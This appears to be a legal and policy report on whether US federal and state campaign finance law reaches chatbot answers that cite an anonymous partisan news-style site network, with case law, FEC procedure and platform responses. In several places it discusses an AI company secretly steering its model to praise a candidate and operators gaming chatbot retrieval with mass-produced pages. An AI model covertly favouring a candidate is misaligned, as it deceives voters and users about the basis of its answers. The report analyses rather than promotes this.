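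Brendan Fischer, then at Campaign Legal Center, thought that neither party wanted to decide what a media entity is. The center's *Newsroom or PAC?* quotes him calling the media exemption "the third rail of campaign finance".

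## Is a chatbot's answer a political advertisement?

Federal campaign finance law almost certainly does not treat ChatGPT's citation of the Kalamazoo Beacon as a political advertisement, because nobody is known to have paid OpenAI for it. The result would be different if the operator had bought an advertisement inside ChatGPT, and could be different if OpenAI had favoured a candidate at a campaign's request.

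### From the web page to the voter

When NPR asked a chatbot about affordability in southwest Michigan, the Beacon's text had to be published, crawled, retrieved, summarized and cited to appear in the answer. Of these steps, normally only publication triggers a duty to disclose who paid. That duty falls mainly on political committees, because unpaid pages run by others don't count as public communications.

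Crawling does not create a duty to disclose, because the Code of Federal Regulations counts only payments to the site, app or platform that carries the message. The network's operator gave AI crawlers permission to copy its pages, which is not a payment. If supplying free text that made ChatGPT more useful counted as payment in kind, almost every public website would be a paying customer of OpenAI. When money does change hands over articles, AI companies usually pay the publishers.

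The same reasoning applies to retrieval. OpenAI sells labelled advertisements, but it is not known to sell places among the pages that ChatGPT retrieves.

ChatGPT's summary is harder to classify because it is new writing. The operator paid for the article but not for the summary's description of Sean McCann's plan as the "most detailed". OpenAI paid for the computing but displayed the answer in its own app, and praise for a plan does not clearly urge anyone to vote.

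A law about mass communication is also hard to apply to an individual answer. Federal law defines a mass mailing as more than 500 identical or substantially similar pieces of mail sent within 30 days, and pieces that differ only in details such as the recipient's name still count. ChatGPT writes each answer separately for one person, and its wording varied even when NPR repeated a query. To treat such answers as one mass message, a regulator would have to decide whether a shared source makes them similar enough.

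The link creates no duty either, even if the page behind it has a disclaimer. Suppose a super PAC ran the Beacon and put a clear notice at the foot of every page. Software that extracts text from web pages often discards headers and footers because they repeat across a site, and a notice displayed as an image may never reach the model. Even a notice that reaches the model may not appear in the answer, because the voter asked about affordability, not funding.

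The super PAC would still have obeyed the law, which requires a notice on its website but does not require OpenAI to repeat it. Unlike someone who sees a paid online advertisement, a reader of a chatbot's answer may have to click through to the website to see the notice, if the answer links there at all. A site operator could make the answer more likely to include this information by naming the payer in the body of the article, but no federal rule requires this.

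### Paying a consultant

Paying a consultant for answer engine optimisation doesn't require an operator to put a disclaimer on its own pages, but the fee can still affect its financial reports. If a nonprofit pays $5,000 to make a "vote for McCann" site easier for chatbots to find, the payment is part of the cost of urging that vote, so it would probably count towards the $250 that triggers a report to the FEC.

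The result may also depend on how the consultant spends the money. A consultant might pay a popular blog to publish an article about McCann, hoping that chatbots would be more likely to cite the blog than a new website. That article would be a public communication because someone paid to place it on another person's site. It would need a disclaimer if a political committee had paid for it or if it urged people to vote for or against a candidate. But the requirement would apply only to the article on the blog, and ChatGPT could cite it without including the disclaimer.

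Paying OpenAI for a higher position in ChatGPT's answers would be an easier case, because it would buy prominence on OpenAI's own app, which is almost exactly what the rule on promotion for a fee describes. No published evidence suggests that the network's operator tried to do this.

### OpenAI's rules on advertisements and campaign use

OpenAI does not accept political advertisements in ChatGPT. Its *Ad policies*, updated on 20 November 2026, prohibit advertisements for or against candidates, parties and referendums, and even those that simply encourage people to vote. They also prohibit advocacy on matters such as taxes and climate policy. OpenAI says on a help page that it does not place advertisements near political topics.

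If OpenAI lifted the ban, a political advertisement in ChatGPT would be a public communication, because the advertiser would be paying for space in another company's app. But a nonprofit that was not a political committee could buy the line "See which House candidate has a plan to cut costs" and link it to the Beacon. Federal law would probably not require a disclaimer, because the line does not clearly urge a vote. Voters could learn from a label such as "Sponsored" that the line was an advertisement, but not who had paid for it.

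OpenAI's own conditions are stricter in this respect. It requires advertisers to give accurate information about their ownership and affiliations, and it reviews both each advertisement and the page it links to. The Beacon's operator would therefore have faced more checks if it had bought an advertisement than it did when ChatGPT cited its site.

OpenAI also restricts what people may write with its products. Its *Political Campaigning Restrictions* allow a campaign to use ChatGPT for research, internal memos and speeches that a person will deliver. They forbid anyone, not just official campaigns, from using it to produce campaign messages at scale, including messages that only imply support for a candidate. They also forbid fake endorsements and other "astroturfed activity", meaning organised campaigning disguised as spontaneous public support.

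If the operator used ChatGPT to write hundreds of near-identical articles for the network, it very probably broke these restrictions, but nobody has identified which model, if any, it used. The restrictions cover only the use of OpenAI's services to create or distribute material, so they would not stop ChatGPT from citing the same articles if a person or another company's model had written them. The penalty for a violation is a restricted account or a similar measure, not a fine from the FEC.

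### When a company's help becomes a contribution

A chatbot company could also favour a candidate on purpose, for example by instructing its model to describe Democrats more warmly. In May 2026, members of Congress warned the heads of seven AI companies that even a small bias could influence voters when one system answers tens of millions of people (Office of Representative Lawler, *Joint Letter to AI Companies on Election*, 2026). Campaign finance law would apply to deliberate favouritism only in limited circumstances.

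Companies may not contribute to federal candidates, and contributions include goods and services as well as money. If OpenAI gave one campaign a free service that it normally sold, that could be an illegal contribution. Doing work on the model at the campaign's request to win votes could also be one. The rule on coordinated communications might not apply, because OpenAI would be publishing the answers in its own app, but the FEC also treats other coordinated spending as a contribution.

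OpenAI would have much more freedom under *Citizens United* if the campaign were not involved. If it made ChatGPT tell people to vote for McCann, it might have to report the cost as an independent expenditure. But federal campaign finance law would probably not require OpenAI to disclose that it had secretly made ChatGPT praise McCann's policies without urging a vote.

The FEC does not appear to have published a decision on chatbot favouritism, but it has considered similar complaints about search, email and social media. In each, it asked whether the company had acted for a genuine commercial reason or to influence an election. Commercial activity isn't a contribution, even if a candidate benefits.

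In October 2020, Twitter stopped users from sharing links to New York Post stories about a laptop said to belong to Joe Biden's son Hunter. The FEC received complaints that this was an illegal gift to the Biden campaign. Twitter replied that it had applied existing rules against hacked material and private information, and that it had written those rules to keep the platform attractive to users and advertisers. In August 2021 the FEC accepted that explanation and dismissed the complaints.

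The complaint about Google's search engine is closer to what a complaint about ChatGPT might look like. It alleged that Google had changed its algorithms to help Biden in 2020, and cited a video in which an executive reportedly spoke of preventing "the next Trump situation". The FEC found the remark too unclear to show a company-wide plan, and saw no sign that Google had updated its algorithms in an unusual way. The complaint also noted that at least eight employees of large technology companies sat on a Biden advisory committee, but the committee had nearly 700 volunteer members. According to the FEC's *MUR #7870*, the commissioners first voted 4–2 to reject the complaint, then reconsidered and rejected it 5–1.

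Republicans had better statistics for their complaint about Gmail. Researchers at North Carolina State University had opened 102 email accounts and subscribed them to campaign mailing lists. In accounts where they left the messages untouched, Gmail sent 67.6 percent of Republican campaign emails and 8.2 percent of Democratic ones to spam. When they moved everything from the spam folder to the inbox, the figures fell to about 5 percent and zero, which suggests that users' choices had a large effect on the filter. Microsoft's Outlook marked more Democratic emails as spam than Republican ones, 95.8 percent compared with 75.4 percent.

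The FEC dismissed the Gmail complaint in January 2023 even though Google had not specifically explained the difference. It reasoned that an unequal effect does not prove an electoral purpose and that spam filters have an obvious commercial use. The vote was 6–0, according to the FEC's *MUR #7991*.

A complaint based on NPR's or NewsGuard's figures would have the same problem. The left-leaning sites in NewsGuard's data appeared in about three times as many answers as the right-leaning ones, while Gmail's filter caught Republican emails at more than eight times the Democratic rate. The ratios measure different things, but the smaller one is unlikely to justify an investigation if the larger one did not.

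Better evidence would show why the company acted, such as an instruction to rank one party's candidates higher, a change that bypassed the company's normal procedures, or a message from a campaign asking for help. Most such evidence would be inside the company, and the FEC usually wants good grounds for suspicion before it investigates.

### Would political bias matter?

Some commissioners would have protected the companies even if they had been biased. In *Statement of Reasons*, Cooksey agreed with the result in the Twitter case but doubted that the evidence showed whether Twitter had applied its rules consistently. He thought this made no difference because Twitter was a publisher and the press exemption covered its decisions about what to carry. He cited a 2016 opinion in which the FEC applied the exemption to Ethiq, a platform that used algorithms to select news.

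That opinion would help OpenAI, since ChatGPT also selects news and presents it to the public. The comparison is imperfect because Cooksey described Twitter's main business as creating and distributing media content, whereas ChatGPT also writes software, translates letters and plans holidays. But a company can have a press function without being mainly a news business, and the FEC could apply the exemption only to ChatGPT's answers about current events.

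In *Supplemental Statement of Reasons*, Dickerson and Trainor agreed with Cooksey about the press exemption and took a broad view of commercial purpose. They noted that the FEC had allowed an app to feature only Democratic candidates because its owners thought this would attract the most customers. By the same logic, a company could sell a chatbot designed for conservatives or progressives. In their view, the commercial argument would not cover a decision made to encourage people to vote a particular way, though the press exemption might still protect the company.

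They also warned that people who search through billions of automated decisions can find political intent where there is none. The warning applies to chatbots, whose answers vary from one attempt to the next. But outsiders can test a chatbot more easily than a social network, by asking the same question many times and swapping the candidates' names or parties. Such a test could establish a bias quite firmly but couldn't show that anyone intended it.

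A third argument is that a favourable answer is not a contribution. In 2024 the FEC dismissed complaints about a public letter in which 51 former intelligence officials had suggested that the Hunter Biden stories were Russian disinformation. Commissioners Cooksey, Dickerson and Trainor wrote in their *Statement of Reasons* that a contribution must be money or something with a market price, and that an effort to influence news coverage has none. A favourable answer from ChatGPT has no price either, as long as OpenAI does not sell political advertising. If it started to, free promotion for one candidate would look much more like a gift of advertising space. *Statement of Reasons* gives the views of only three of the six commissioners, and the FEC's lawyers had wanted to interpret "anything of value" more broadly.

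Conservative critics think the FEC has been far too generous to technology companies. MRC Free Speech America (2025) calls the commercial exemption "fictitious" and complains that individuals must report the political advertisements they buy, while a platform can suppress the same advertisements or run them for free without consequence. The FEC had already used the same reasoning in 1994 for companies selling tapes of candidates, and in 2005 for the distributors of *Fahrenheit 9/11*, a film critical of President George W. Bush, so the history doesn't support the claim that it invented the exemption for these cases. But the critics are right that the test is easy to pass. Almost any decision about content can be described as protecting a brand, and the FEC accepted Google's account without an investigation.

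### Disguised advertising and foreign money

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has long told businesses not to make advertisements look like news. Its authority covers unfair or deceptive practices in commerce, so it could act against a fake local newspaper set up to sell mattresses. But the Beacon was promoting a candidate and had nothing to sell. The First Amendment also protects political speech more strongly than commercial advertising, so it is difficult to apply the same rule to both.

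But a chatbot is a product, and its maker can deceive customers about it. In July 2026 the FTC proposed a policy statement about AI companies that distort answers for undisclosed ideological reasons. Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Ideological Manipulation* (2026) explains that such distortion could count as deception if it departs from what users ask for or reasonably expect. Secret favouritism that campaign finance law does not cover might still break consumer law. The proposal fits the Beacon case poorly because an outsider took advantage of OpenAI's search system, and there is no sign that OpenAI meant to favour McCann.

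Officials could also use this kind of consumer law to put political pressure on AI companies. The New Republic reported that in July 2025, Missouri's attorney general sent demand letters to four of them because their chatbots had ranked Donald Trump last among recent presidents on antisemitism. Such a ranking is an opinion, and a company could reasonably fear that officials would call any unwelcome answer deceptive.

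Foreign funding would change the legal analysis more than anything the operator did to attract chatbots. Federal law bans foreign nationals, other than permanent residents, from spending money to urge votes in federal, state or local elections. A foreign government that paid for the network's ten opinion sites would have broken the law, regardless of the amount it spent or any notice it displayed. Whether the ban covers the news-style sites is less certain, because in *Bluman v. FEC* (2011) a federal court read it as allowing speech about issues that does not expressly support or oppose a candidate.

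A person in the United States who ran the sites for a foreign government might also have to register under the Foreign Agents Registration Act and label the material. A chatbot's summary could omit that label, just as it could omit a campaign disclaimer.

### Advertising or ordinary publishing?

The network had much in common with advertising. The Beacon existed to promote one candidate and disguised this as journalism. Its articles could reach voters just as they were comparing candidates, when a campaign would normally pay a good deal for their attention.

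But the operator could not choose which voters saw the material, as an advertiser on Facebook can. It had no contract with OpenAI, no control over ChatGPT's wording and no guarantee that the citations would continue. In these respects the Beacon was more like a press release. Campaigns send press releases to newspapers hoping for favourable coverage, and a story based on one does not become an advertisement just because the campaign wanted it to appear.

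A press release normally names its sender, though, so a reporter can take the sender's interests into account. ChatGPT received something closer to an unsigned press release disguised as another newspaper's story.

The Beacon's pages therefore come close to advertising in substance, but ChatGPT's answer does not. OpenAI is not known to have received anything for the citation or to have wanted McCann to win. If a source's political purpose were enough to make an answer an advertisement, an answer that cited Senator Jon Ossoff's campaign website would be one too. OpenAI might then stop citing campaign websites, and voters would lose a useful source on what candidates propose.

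Payment is a crude test for advertising, but it avoids that result and means the platform has a customer it can ask for a name. ChatGPT has no such customer when it cites a page for free.

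## Do state laws cover what federal rules leave out?

State law could require an anonymous campaign website to name its backer, but Michigan's law probably did not do this in autumn 2026. Maine's law did in 2010, and a federal court upheld a fine against the man who ran such a site. Courts have been much less willing to let states impose duties on companies that carry other people's political speech.

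The network also promoted candidates for state and local office, and federal disclaimer rules do not cover those elections. Bot Mutiny reported that in NPR's test, ChatGPT cited one of the network's sites, the Wolverine State Report, for all five Michigan city council candidates the site had covered. Any campaign finance rule that applied to the site's pages about them would have been Michigan's.

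The Kalamazoo Beacon is about a candidate for Congress. Michigan's campaign finance law excludes federal offices for nearly all purposes, so it doesn't cover the site.

### Michigan's "paid for by" rule

The *Michigan Campaign Finance Act* requires billboards, posters, pamphlets and "other printed matter" about an election or candidate to show the name and address of whoever paid. Paid radio and television advertisements must also name the payer. Anyone who knowingly breaks the rule can face a fine of up to $1,000, 93 days in jail, or both. The version in force in July 2025 did not mention websites.

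Michigan officials could argue that a website must carry identification, even though a web page is not printed matter in the ordinary sense. The state regulation *Printed material or other campaign media; identification or disclaimer; exemption* requires "any other medium used for campaign purposes" to carry the identification that the act provides for. However, the act provides for identification only on the media it lists, and a court would probably hesitate to let a regulation add a duty backed by a jail sentence.

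Michigan's rule on printed matter also exempts individuals who act independently of candidates and committees. A lone supporter of a council candidate could hand out unsigned leaflets, so it would be odd if the same person had to put their name on a website.

### What Proposal 2 changed

Michigan voters approved new campaign finance rules on 3 November 2026, according to Michigan Public's *Proposal 2 for 'money out of politics' passes in Michigan* (2026). The measure mainly restricts political spending by utilities and large government contractors, but it also updates the disclosure rules. Under the state constitution, a voter-approved law takes effect ten days after the official declaration of the result, so the measure could not apply to anything the network published before the election.

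The text of the measure, *2026 Initiative Petition 1*, came from the group Michiganders for Money Out of Politics. The measure adds "internet communication" to the list of items that must say who paid for them, but it defines the term almost exactly as the FEC does, so only messages placed or promoted for a fee count. The new rule covers a Facebook advertisement for a council candidate but not a free article on the Wolverine State Report. The measure also weakens the argument based on the older regulation, because voters have now adopted a definition that limits the online rule to paid placement.

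Another part of the measure could be read to cover unpaid articles, but it probably doesn't. The notice rule now applies to "electioneering communications", which name a candidate in the 100 days before a general election and target the relevant voters. The definition lists paid internet messages and then adds "any other form of general public communication", which, read literally, could include an unpaid website. But that reading would make it nearly pointless to have limited internet messages to paid ones.

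The reporting rules may go further than the notice rule. Michigan previously counted a message as campaign spending only if it used words such as "vote for", "elect" or "defeat". Under Proposal 2, campaign spending also includes a "public communication" that promotes, supports, attacks or opposes a candidate without such words. The measure does not define "public communication" in the sections it amends, but it describes an internet communication as a public communication that somebody paid to place or promote, which implies that some public communications are unpaid. If state officials accept that reading, the operator of a site like the Wolverine State Report might have to report its costs to the state without having to tell readers who paid.

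A company or nonprofit becomes a committee, with regular reporting duties, once it spends $500 in a year to influence Michigan elections. An individual cannot be a committee but must report independent spending above $500.01. Ballotpedia's (2026) summary of the measure gives the same figure. A cheap network could stay below both limits. Domain names for all 37 websites, which covered six states, would have cost about $450. The operator would therefore have reached $500 in Michigan only if it also spent a fair amount on writing or consultants.

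Donor reports for electioneering communications start at $5,000, which is even further above the likely cost of such a site. Bridge Michigan reported that at least 11 other states already required groups to disclose who funds advertisements that discuss candidates without urging a vote. States passed these laws in response to expensive advertising campaigns.

Michigan also has its own press exemption, which covers what a newspaper, magazine or "other periodical or publication" spends on news and commentary about candidates "in the regular course of publication". Unlike the federal exemption, it does not exclude outlets that a party or candidate owns. The Wolverine State Report would still have to show that it had a regular course of publication when the site was only seven weeks old.

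### Does AI-written text count?

VisionHeight suspected that the operator had used AI to write some of the articles. Even if the firm was right, Michigan's rule on AI in political advertising would not apply to those articles. The rule requires a notice on political advertisements "generated in whole or substantially by artificial intelligence", but only if they contain an AI-made image, audio recording or video, not just AI-written text.

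The rule also covers only a "paid advertisement", so adding an AI-made picture to an unpaid article would not bring the article under the rule. The statute's examples include native advertising, which imitates the articles around it. The Beacon's style fits that description, but a native advertisement runs in space bought from a publisher, and the network's operator published on its own sites. The operator could be said to have "paid" for the articles if it hired writers or bought an AI subscription, but that reading would make almost everything on a business's website a paid advertisement.

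Proposal 2 does not change this. Ballotpedia's summary mentions disclaimers for internet advertisements made with AI, but the only AI notice in the petition is for prerecorded telephone messages, and Michigan already required it.

Unlike Michigan's other campaign rules, its AI rule expressly covers candidates for federal office. As written, it would require anyone who bought an advertisement for Sean McCann with an AI-made video to include a notice. But federal law overrides many state rules on financing federal campaigns, and Elias Law Group, a firm that represents Democrats, warns of "material questions" about whether Michigan can apply its AI rules to federal campaigns. The penalties are small, at up to $250 for a first violation and $1,000 for each later one.

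### Maine's fine for an anonymous website

Maine offers the clearest contrast because it once fined someone for an unpaid campaign website. In 2010 the political consultant Dennis Bailey created the Cutler Files, an anonymous site attacking Eliot Cutler, an independent candidate for governor. Bailey spent $91.38 on the domain name, two months of hosting and research materials. The site received 46,989 page requests before it closed four days ahead of the election.

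Maine's disclosure law at the time covered messages on "publicly accessible sites on the Internet" that urged people to elect or defeat a candidate. In the last 35 days before a general election, it also covered messages that merely named a candidate, if their purpose was to influence the vote. The law applied even if a person paid only the small cost of running their own site and bought no space on anyone else's. The state's ethics commission fined Bailey $200 for leaving out a name and address.

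In *Bailey v. State of Maine Commission on Governmental Ethics and Election Practices* (2012), the U.S. District Court for the District of Maine upheld the fine. Bailey relied on Margaret McIntyre's Supreme Court victory over unsigned leaflets, but the court saw little resemblance between the cases. McIntyre had opposed a local school tax, while Bailey had attacked Cutler, a candidate for governor, while working for one of his opponents. The site had also falsely said that its authors were not affiliated with any candidate. The court did not think the three or four hostile voicemails Bailey received after coming forward amounted to the threats or harassment that can justify an exemption. Bailey did not appeal, according to the Federalist Society.

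The court also agreed that the Cutler Files was not a news publication. The site covered only one candidate, appeared just before the election and closed after two months, so it was "more like a negative campaign flyer than a periodical publication". The Beacon has the same weakness, while the Wolverine State Report has a slightly better case because it covered several candidates, though it was just as new. The court added that the result could have been different if Bailey's site had lasted longer or had a track record, which gives operators a reason to start early and keep publishing after the vote.

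*Bailey* does not settle how a court would treat the network. The case for requiring disclosure would be at least as strong as it was against Bailey if a party or consultant ran the network, but weaker if a private supporter with no campaign job ran it.

Maine has since exempted internet activity costing less than $100, which would have spared Bailey. According to the Institute for Free Speech, which opposes many campaign finance rules, the state also tightened its press exemption. A publication must publicly name its owners, and it must either have covered a variety of topics for at least 12 months or persuade officials that it will continue after the election. The institute calls this "an informal media licensing scheme". The complaint has some merit, since a genuine local newspaper that opened in September would have to ask officials for the exemption. But the ownership requirement would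 also prevent an anonymous site from claiming the exemption.

The Maine Legislature's *Publication or distribution of political communications* (2025) listed publicly accessible websites. The current version, *Publication or distribution of political public communications*, refers instead to a "public communication", so its effect on unpaid websites depends on how the state defines that term.

The case also shows that a broad law may achieve little before an election. Cutler's campaign complained on 7 September 2010, and the commission authorised an investigation two days later. By about 10 September the site carried a statement that no candidate had authorised it, but it never named Bailey, who came forward only after the commission's meeting in December. Cutler had lost the election by less than two percentage points. There is no evidence that the site affected the result, but people voted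 without knowing that a rival campaign's consultant had written the site.

### Can a state make the publisher disclose?

Maryland tried to make websites share the work of disclosure. After Russian interference in the 2016 election, it extended its existing rules to people who bought political advertisements online. It also began requiring websites that sold such advertisements and had at least 100,000 monthly visitors to publish, within 48 hours of a sale, the buyer's name, who controlled the buyer, and the price. These websites also had to keep records for state inspectors. The Washington Post and other news publishers sued.

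In *The Washington Post v. McManus* (2019), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fourth Circuit upheld an order that stopped Maryland from enforcing the website duties against those publishers. The court reasoned that a campaign will usually accept disclosure because it wants to win, but a newspaper that finds political advertisements troublesome can refuse them. Google had already stopped accepting political advertisements in Maryland because of the law.

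The judges also thought the law poorly suited to its main purpose. Maryland acknowledged that the Russian effort had worked "primarily through unpaid posts", which the law did not cover. The state said it had left them out because it was unsure whether the Constitution allowed it to regulate unpaid, anonymous speech. The court did not decide that question. A law that covered unpaid websites would address more of the problem, but it would also burden many more speakers.

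*McManus* binds federal courts in Maryland, Virginia, West Virginia and the Carolinas, but not in Michigan or Maine. It is also fairly narrow, since it concerned news publishers and the judges declined to say how they would treat social media. The publishers had not challenged Maryland's rules for advertisement buyers, so the decision left those in place. That fits with *Bailey*, in which the duty to disclose fell on the person who had made and paid for the message.

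### California's deepfake laws

California went beyond disclosure in September 2024 with two laws on deceptive election media. AB 2655 required large online platforms to remove certain deceptive content about candidates. AB 2839 barred people from distributing such material in the 120 days before an election. Christopher Kohls, who had made a parody video with an AI imitation of Kamala Harris's voice, sued within minutes of the governor's signature, according to *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024) by the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute, which represents him. The social network X and the satirical site the Babylon Bee brought their own challenges.

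Judge John Mendez ruled against both laws in August 2025, for different reasons. He found that AB 2655 conflicted with Section 230, the federal law that generally protects online services from liability for what their users post (The Washington Times, 2025). He found that AB 2839 violated the First Amendment. Daily Journal's *Judge strikes down California deepfake law as unconstitutional* (2025) quotes his finding that it discriminated by "content, viewpoint, and speaker". California argued that satirists could avoid the ban by adding a label, but Mendez thought a compulsory label would "kill the joke".

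California appealed in September 2025, and the published summary of the challengers' reply deals with AB 2655. Outside groups were still filing briefs in spring 2026, including FIRE's *Brief of Amici Curiae Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression and TechFreedom* (2026). No decision from the appeals court has been found, so Mendez's rulings appear to stand.

Neither law fit the network well, because it is not known to have published fake recordings or false statements about candidates. The ruling on AB 2839 is more useful as a guide to what a state could do next. A ban on "fake newspapers" would require officials to decide which publications were genuine, much as California's law required them to decide which videos were deceptive. A rule like the one Maine enforced against Bailey would require every site urging a vote to say who paid for it, without restricting the site's content.

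### Federal efforts to override state AI laws

In 2025, Republicans in Congress proposed a ten-year ban on most state AI regulation, but the Senate voted 99–1 to drop it. That December, President Trump used an executive order to direct the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, and no court is known to have struck down a state election rule as a result of this one.

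Michigan's notice for AI-made advertisements could become a target because it singles out AI. The state's "paid for by" rule is much safer because it applies whether a person or a model wrote the message. A rule like Maine's would be too, unless Congress wrote a ban broad enough to cover ordinary election laws.

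## Who can act on undisclosed content in chatbot answers?

In the weeks before the 2026 election, search engine and chatbot companies were better placed than any regulator to act against the network. They could stop showing a website without knowing who owned it. The FEC generally needs to know who broke the law. It also needs four votes to proceed, and it had only two members in autumn 2026.

### Complaining about an unknown operator

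Anyone who believes someone has broken federal campaign finance law can file a complaint. According to the FEC's guide, the complaint must be sworn and notarised and include the complainant's name and address, so a person cannot file one anonymously, even about an anonymous website.

A complainant may not have to name the operator. Under the enforcement rules on eCFR, a complaint "shall" be notarised but only "should" identify everyone it accuses. Showing a violation is harder, because it depends on who ran the site. If a political committee ran the Kalamazoo Beacon, the missing disclaimer broke federal rules, but a company running the same site probably had nothing to disclose. A complainant could allege on "information and belief" that a Democratic committee was responsible, but should also give the source of that belief, and the sites' support for Democrats would be weak evidence.

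The ten opinion sites would make a stronger case. Most kinds of operator would have had to report spending more than $250 on urging votes in a single race, but nobody outside the network knows what the sites cost.

Once the FEC receives a proper complaint, its lawyers have five working days to notify the accused, who then has 15 days to reply. The lawyers then recommend what to do next. An investigation can begin only if at least four commissioners find "reason to believe" that somebody has broken the law or is about to. The FEC can then subpoena anyone with relevant records, including the company that sold the domain names. So the commissioners would have to vote before they could demand the billing records that might show whether the network had broken any rule.

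After the investigation, the FEC's lawyers write a brief, and the accused has another 15 days to answer it. Four commissioners must then find "probable cause". The FEC tries to negotiate a settlement for 30 to 90 days, though it can stop after 15 days if the finding comes within 45 days before an election. If the talks fail, four commissioners can vote to sue.

The FEC can also open a case on its own initiative or after a referral from another agency. It generally negotiates penalties 25 to 75 percent lower for people who report themselves, but an unidentified operator has little reason to come forward.

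### The timetable and the missing quorum

Suppose somebody had complained on 15 September, the day the sites were set up, and the FEC had needed no time to investigate, write or vote. Its notice to the operator would have been due by 22 September. If the operator had used all the time allowed, it could have replied to the complaint on 7 October and to the FEC lawyers' brief on 22 October. The shortest permitted settlement period would then have ended on 6 November, three days after the election.

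VisionHeight did not publish its report on the network until 14 October. If somebody had complained to the FEC that day, the operator could have had until 5 November to reply. Until the operator replied or the deadline passed, the only action the FEC could have taken was to dismiss the complaint.

Real cases have taken much longer. The FEC took until 2019 to decide the Illinois complaint about newspaper articles from August 2016, and in March 2022 it dismissed the 2020 complaint about Courier Newsroom.

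In autumn 2026 the FEC could not have taken even the first vote because it had no quorum. It had lacked one since 1 May 2025, according to its *Notice of Lack of Quorum* (2026), which told a court that the agency could not authorise its lawyers to defend a lawsuit. Two Republican commissioners had resigned, and President Trump had fired a Democrat, Ellen Weintraub. A third Republican left later in 2025, leaving two Democrats, Shana Broussard and Dara Lindenbaum.

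The FEC's inability to enforce campaign finance law was well known before the network became news. CBS News reported it on 7 October under the headline *Weeks before Election Day, the nation's campaign finance regulator can't enforce the law* (2026). The article opens with a request about AI that two House members, the Republican Mike Lawler and the Democrat Josh Gottheimer, sent to the FEC in July, two months before the network existed. The commission could not have made a new rule in response.

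Meanwhile, the number of stalled enforcement matters doubled in a year, from 154 to 307, according to Public Citizen, a group that campaigns for stricter rules on money in politics. *Trump's FEC Nominees Will Finally Get a Senate Vote* (Greenwood, 2026) reported that about a third of the backlog was close to the five-year limit for seeking civil penalties. A case about the network would not reach that limit until autumn 2031, so a late penalty remains possible. But a long delay can also end in dismissal. Axios' *"Perfect storm" blocks Trump-era FEC probes* (August 2021) described the FEC dropping legitimate cases as it cleared an earlier backlog.

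The Senate was due to vote on two Republican nominees, Ashley Stow and Andrew Woodson, on the evening of 7 December, as Greenwood (2026) reported in *FEC on the Cusp of Regaining Quorum as Senate Prepares to Vote*. Their confirmation would bring the FEC to four members, two from each party. Enforcement takes four votes, so all four members would have to agree to proceed, and a two-to-two split like the one over the Illinois newspapers would still block an investigation.

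### Courts, prosecutors and public complaints

A complainant can go to federal court if the FEC dismisses a complaint or takes too long to act on it. The Fulcrum described a case from 2020, when the commission had also lost its quorum. Judge Royce Lamberth gave the commission until 12 January to act on Campaign Legal Center's complaint about a group called Iowa Values. If it did not act, Campaign Legal Center could sue the group directly. This route does not require four commission votes, but anyone suing over the network would still have to find out whom to sue.

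The Congressional Research Service has pointed out that the loss of a quorum does not affect criminal enforcement by the Justice Department. But prosecutors must prove that a violation was knowing and wilful, and many campaign finance crimes involve at least $2,000, which may be more than the network cost. State officials could have acted only under state law, and Maine's fine for the Cutler Files also came after people had voted.

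No complaint, official letter or investigation about the network is publicly known. One could still exist, because the FEC must keep its cases confidential until it resolves them. But complainants may publicise their own complaints, and campaign groups often do.

### How OpenAI and Google responded

OpenAI defended ChatGPT's range of sources and said it acts when it learns of problems. But in NPR's later check, ChatGPT still cited the Beacon in all five answers, and it was unclear what OpenAI had changed, according to Bot Mutiny.

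ChatGPT cited the Beacon in all five answers, a small sample but enough to show that the citation was not a rare accident. If the answers were independent, the true citation rate for that question was probably above 55 percent, because any lower rate would produce five citations in a row less than one time in twenty. However, queries run close together may draw on the same stored search results. Either way, OpenAI had evidently not stopped ChatGPT from using the site.

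Only some of the five answers still called Sean McCann's plan the most detailed. OpenAI might have adjusted how ChatGPT compares candidates, but the change could also have been ordinary variation between answers.

At least one of the sites reached Google's first page of results in early October, and Google said it had since taken "swift action" against a policy violation. NPR found none of the sites there later that month. If Google's action was the reason, the company dealt with the problem within about three weeks, without needing to know who ran the sites.

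It is unclear which policy Google applied. Its published spam rules forbid mass-producing pages mainly to manipulate search rankings, whether a person or an AI model writes them. A search company could apply such a rule to the network without deciding whether the sites were journalism or which party they helped.

### What can a chatbot filter out?

In August 2026, NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* reported more encouraging results on a different problem. NPR and NewsGuard took 15 false stories spread by Russia, China and Iran and wrote two questions about each, one neutral and one that assumed the story was true. They put the 30 questions to six chatbots that could search the web.

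When asked why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled, every chatbot rejected the premise. On average, the chatbots debunked the false stories about three-quarters of the time. They left these stories unchallenged less often than ordinary search results did.

The chatbots achieved this by disputing the claims. Asked about a petition in Taiwan, for example, ChatGPT warned that the reported numbers seemed to come from Chinese state media. AI answers still cited state-controlled and state-aligned media about as often as search engines linked to them. The choice of sources may still have mattered, since Claude cited state-aligned sites more often when it failed to debunk a story than when it succeeded.

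Checking claims against better evidence would not have helped a chatbot much with the Beacon, because no false statements in the site's 16 stories have come to light. An article that accurately describes McCann's plan but leaves out the Republican Bill Huizenga's is misleading only because of that omission. To notice it, a chatbot would have to look for Huizenga's plan separately. If it found only a sentence or two, a fair summary of the available text would still make McCann look better prepared.

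Local races with little news coverage make this harder. Morgan Wack of the University of Zurich, whom NPR interviewed about the August test, has found that AI tools give inaccurate information more often when there are many questionable sources and few reliable ones.

Blocking websites has a mixed record. *AI and Data Voids* (Sadeghi, 2025) describes the Pravda network, about 150 Russian sites that publish tens of thousands of articles a week. By May 2025, some chatbots had stopped citing these sites but were repeating their false stories from other Russian propaganda outlets. Sadeghi stresses the limits of blocking despite working for NewsGuard, which sells data for this kind of filtering.

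Blocking might work better against the Beacon, because the deception was in the source rather than the claims. The operator could have replaced a blocked site cheaply, but a new one launched in late October would have had little time to appear in search results.

### Comparing the remedies

Some proposals would make the operator disclose more, while others would change how chatbots handle the pages. The table shows how each would probably have affected the Beacon and the opinion site that urged people to vote for McCann, assuming that neither belonged to a political committee.

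| Remedy | The Beacon | The opinion site | Who could adopt it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclaimer on every website that urges a vote | No change | Would have to name the payer | Congress |
| Owner disclosure on sites that present themselves as news | Would have to name its owner | Covered only if it presented itself as news | Congress or a state |
| Source labels in answers | Could appear with a warning | Could appear with a warning | Chatbot companies |
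| Demotion of new single-subject sites | Fewer citations | Fewer citations | Search and chatbot companies |
| Refusal to rank candidates | Could still appear, without the praise | Could still appear | Chatbot companies |

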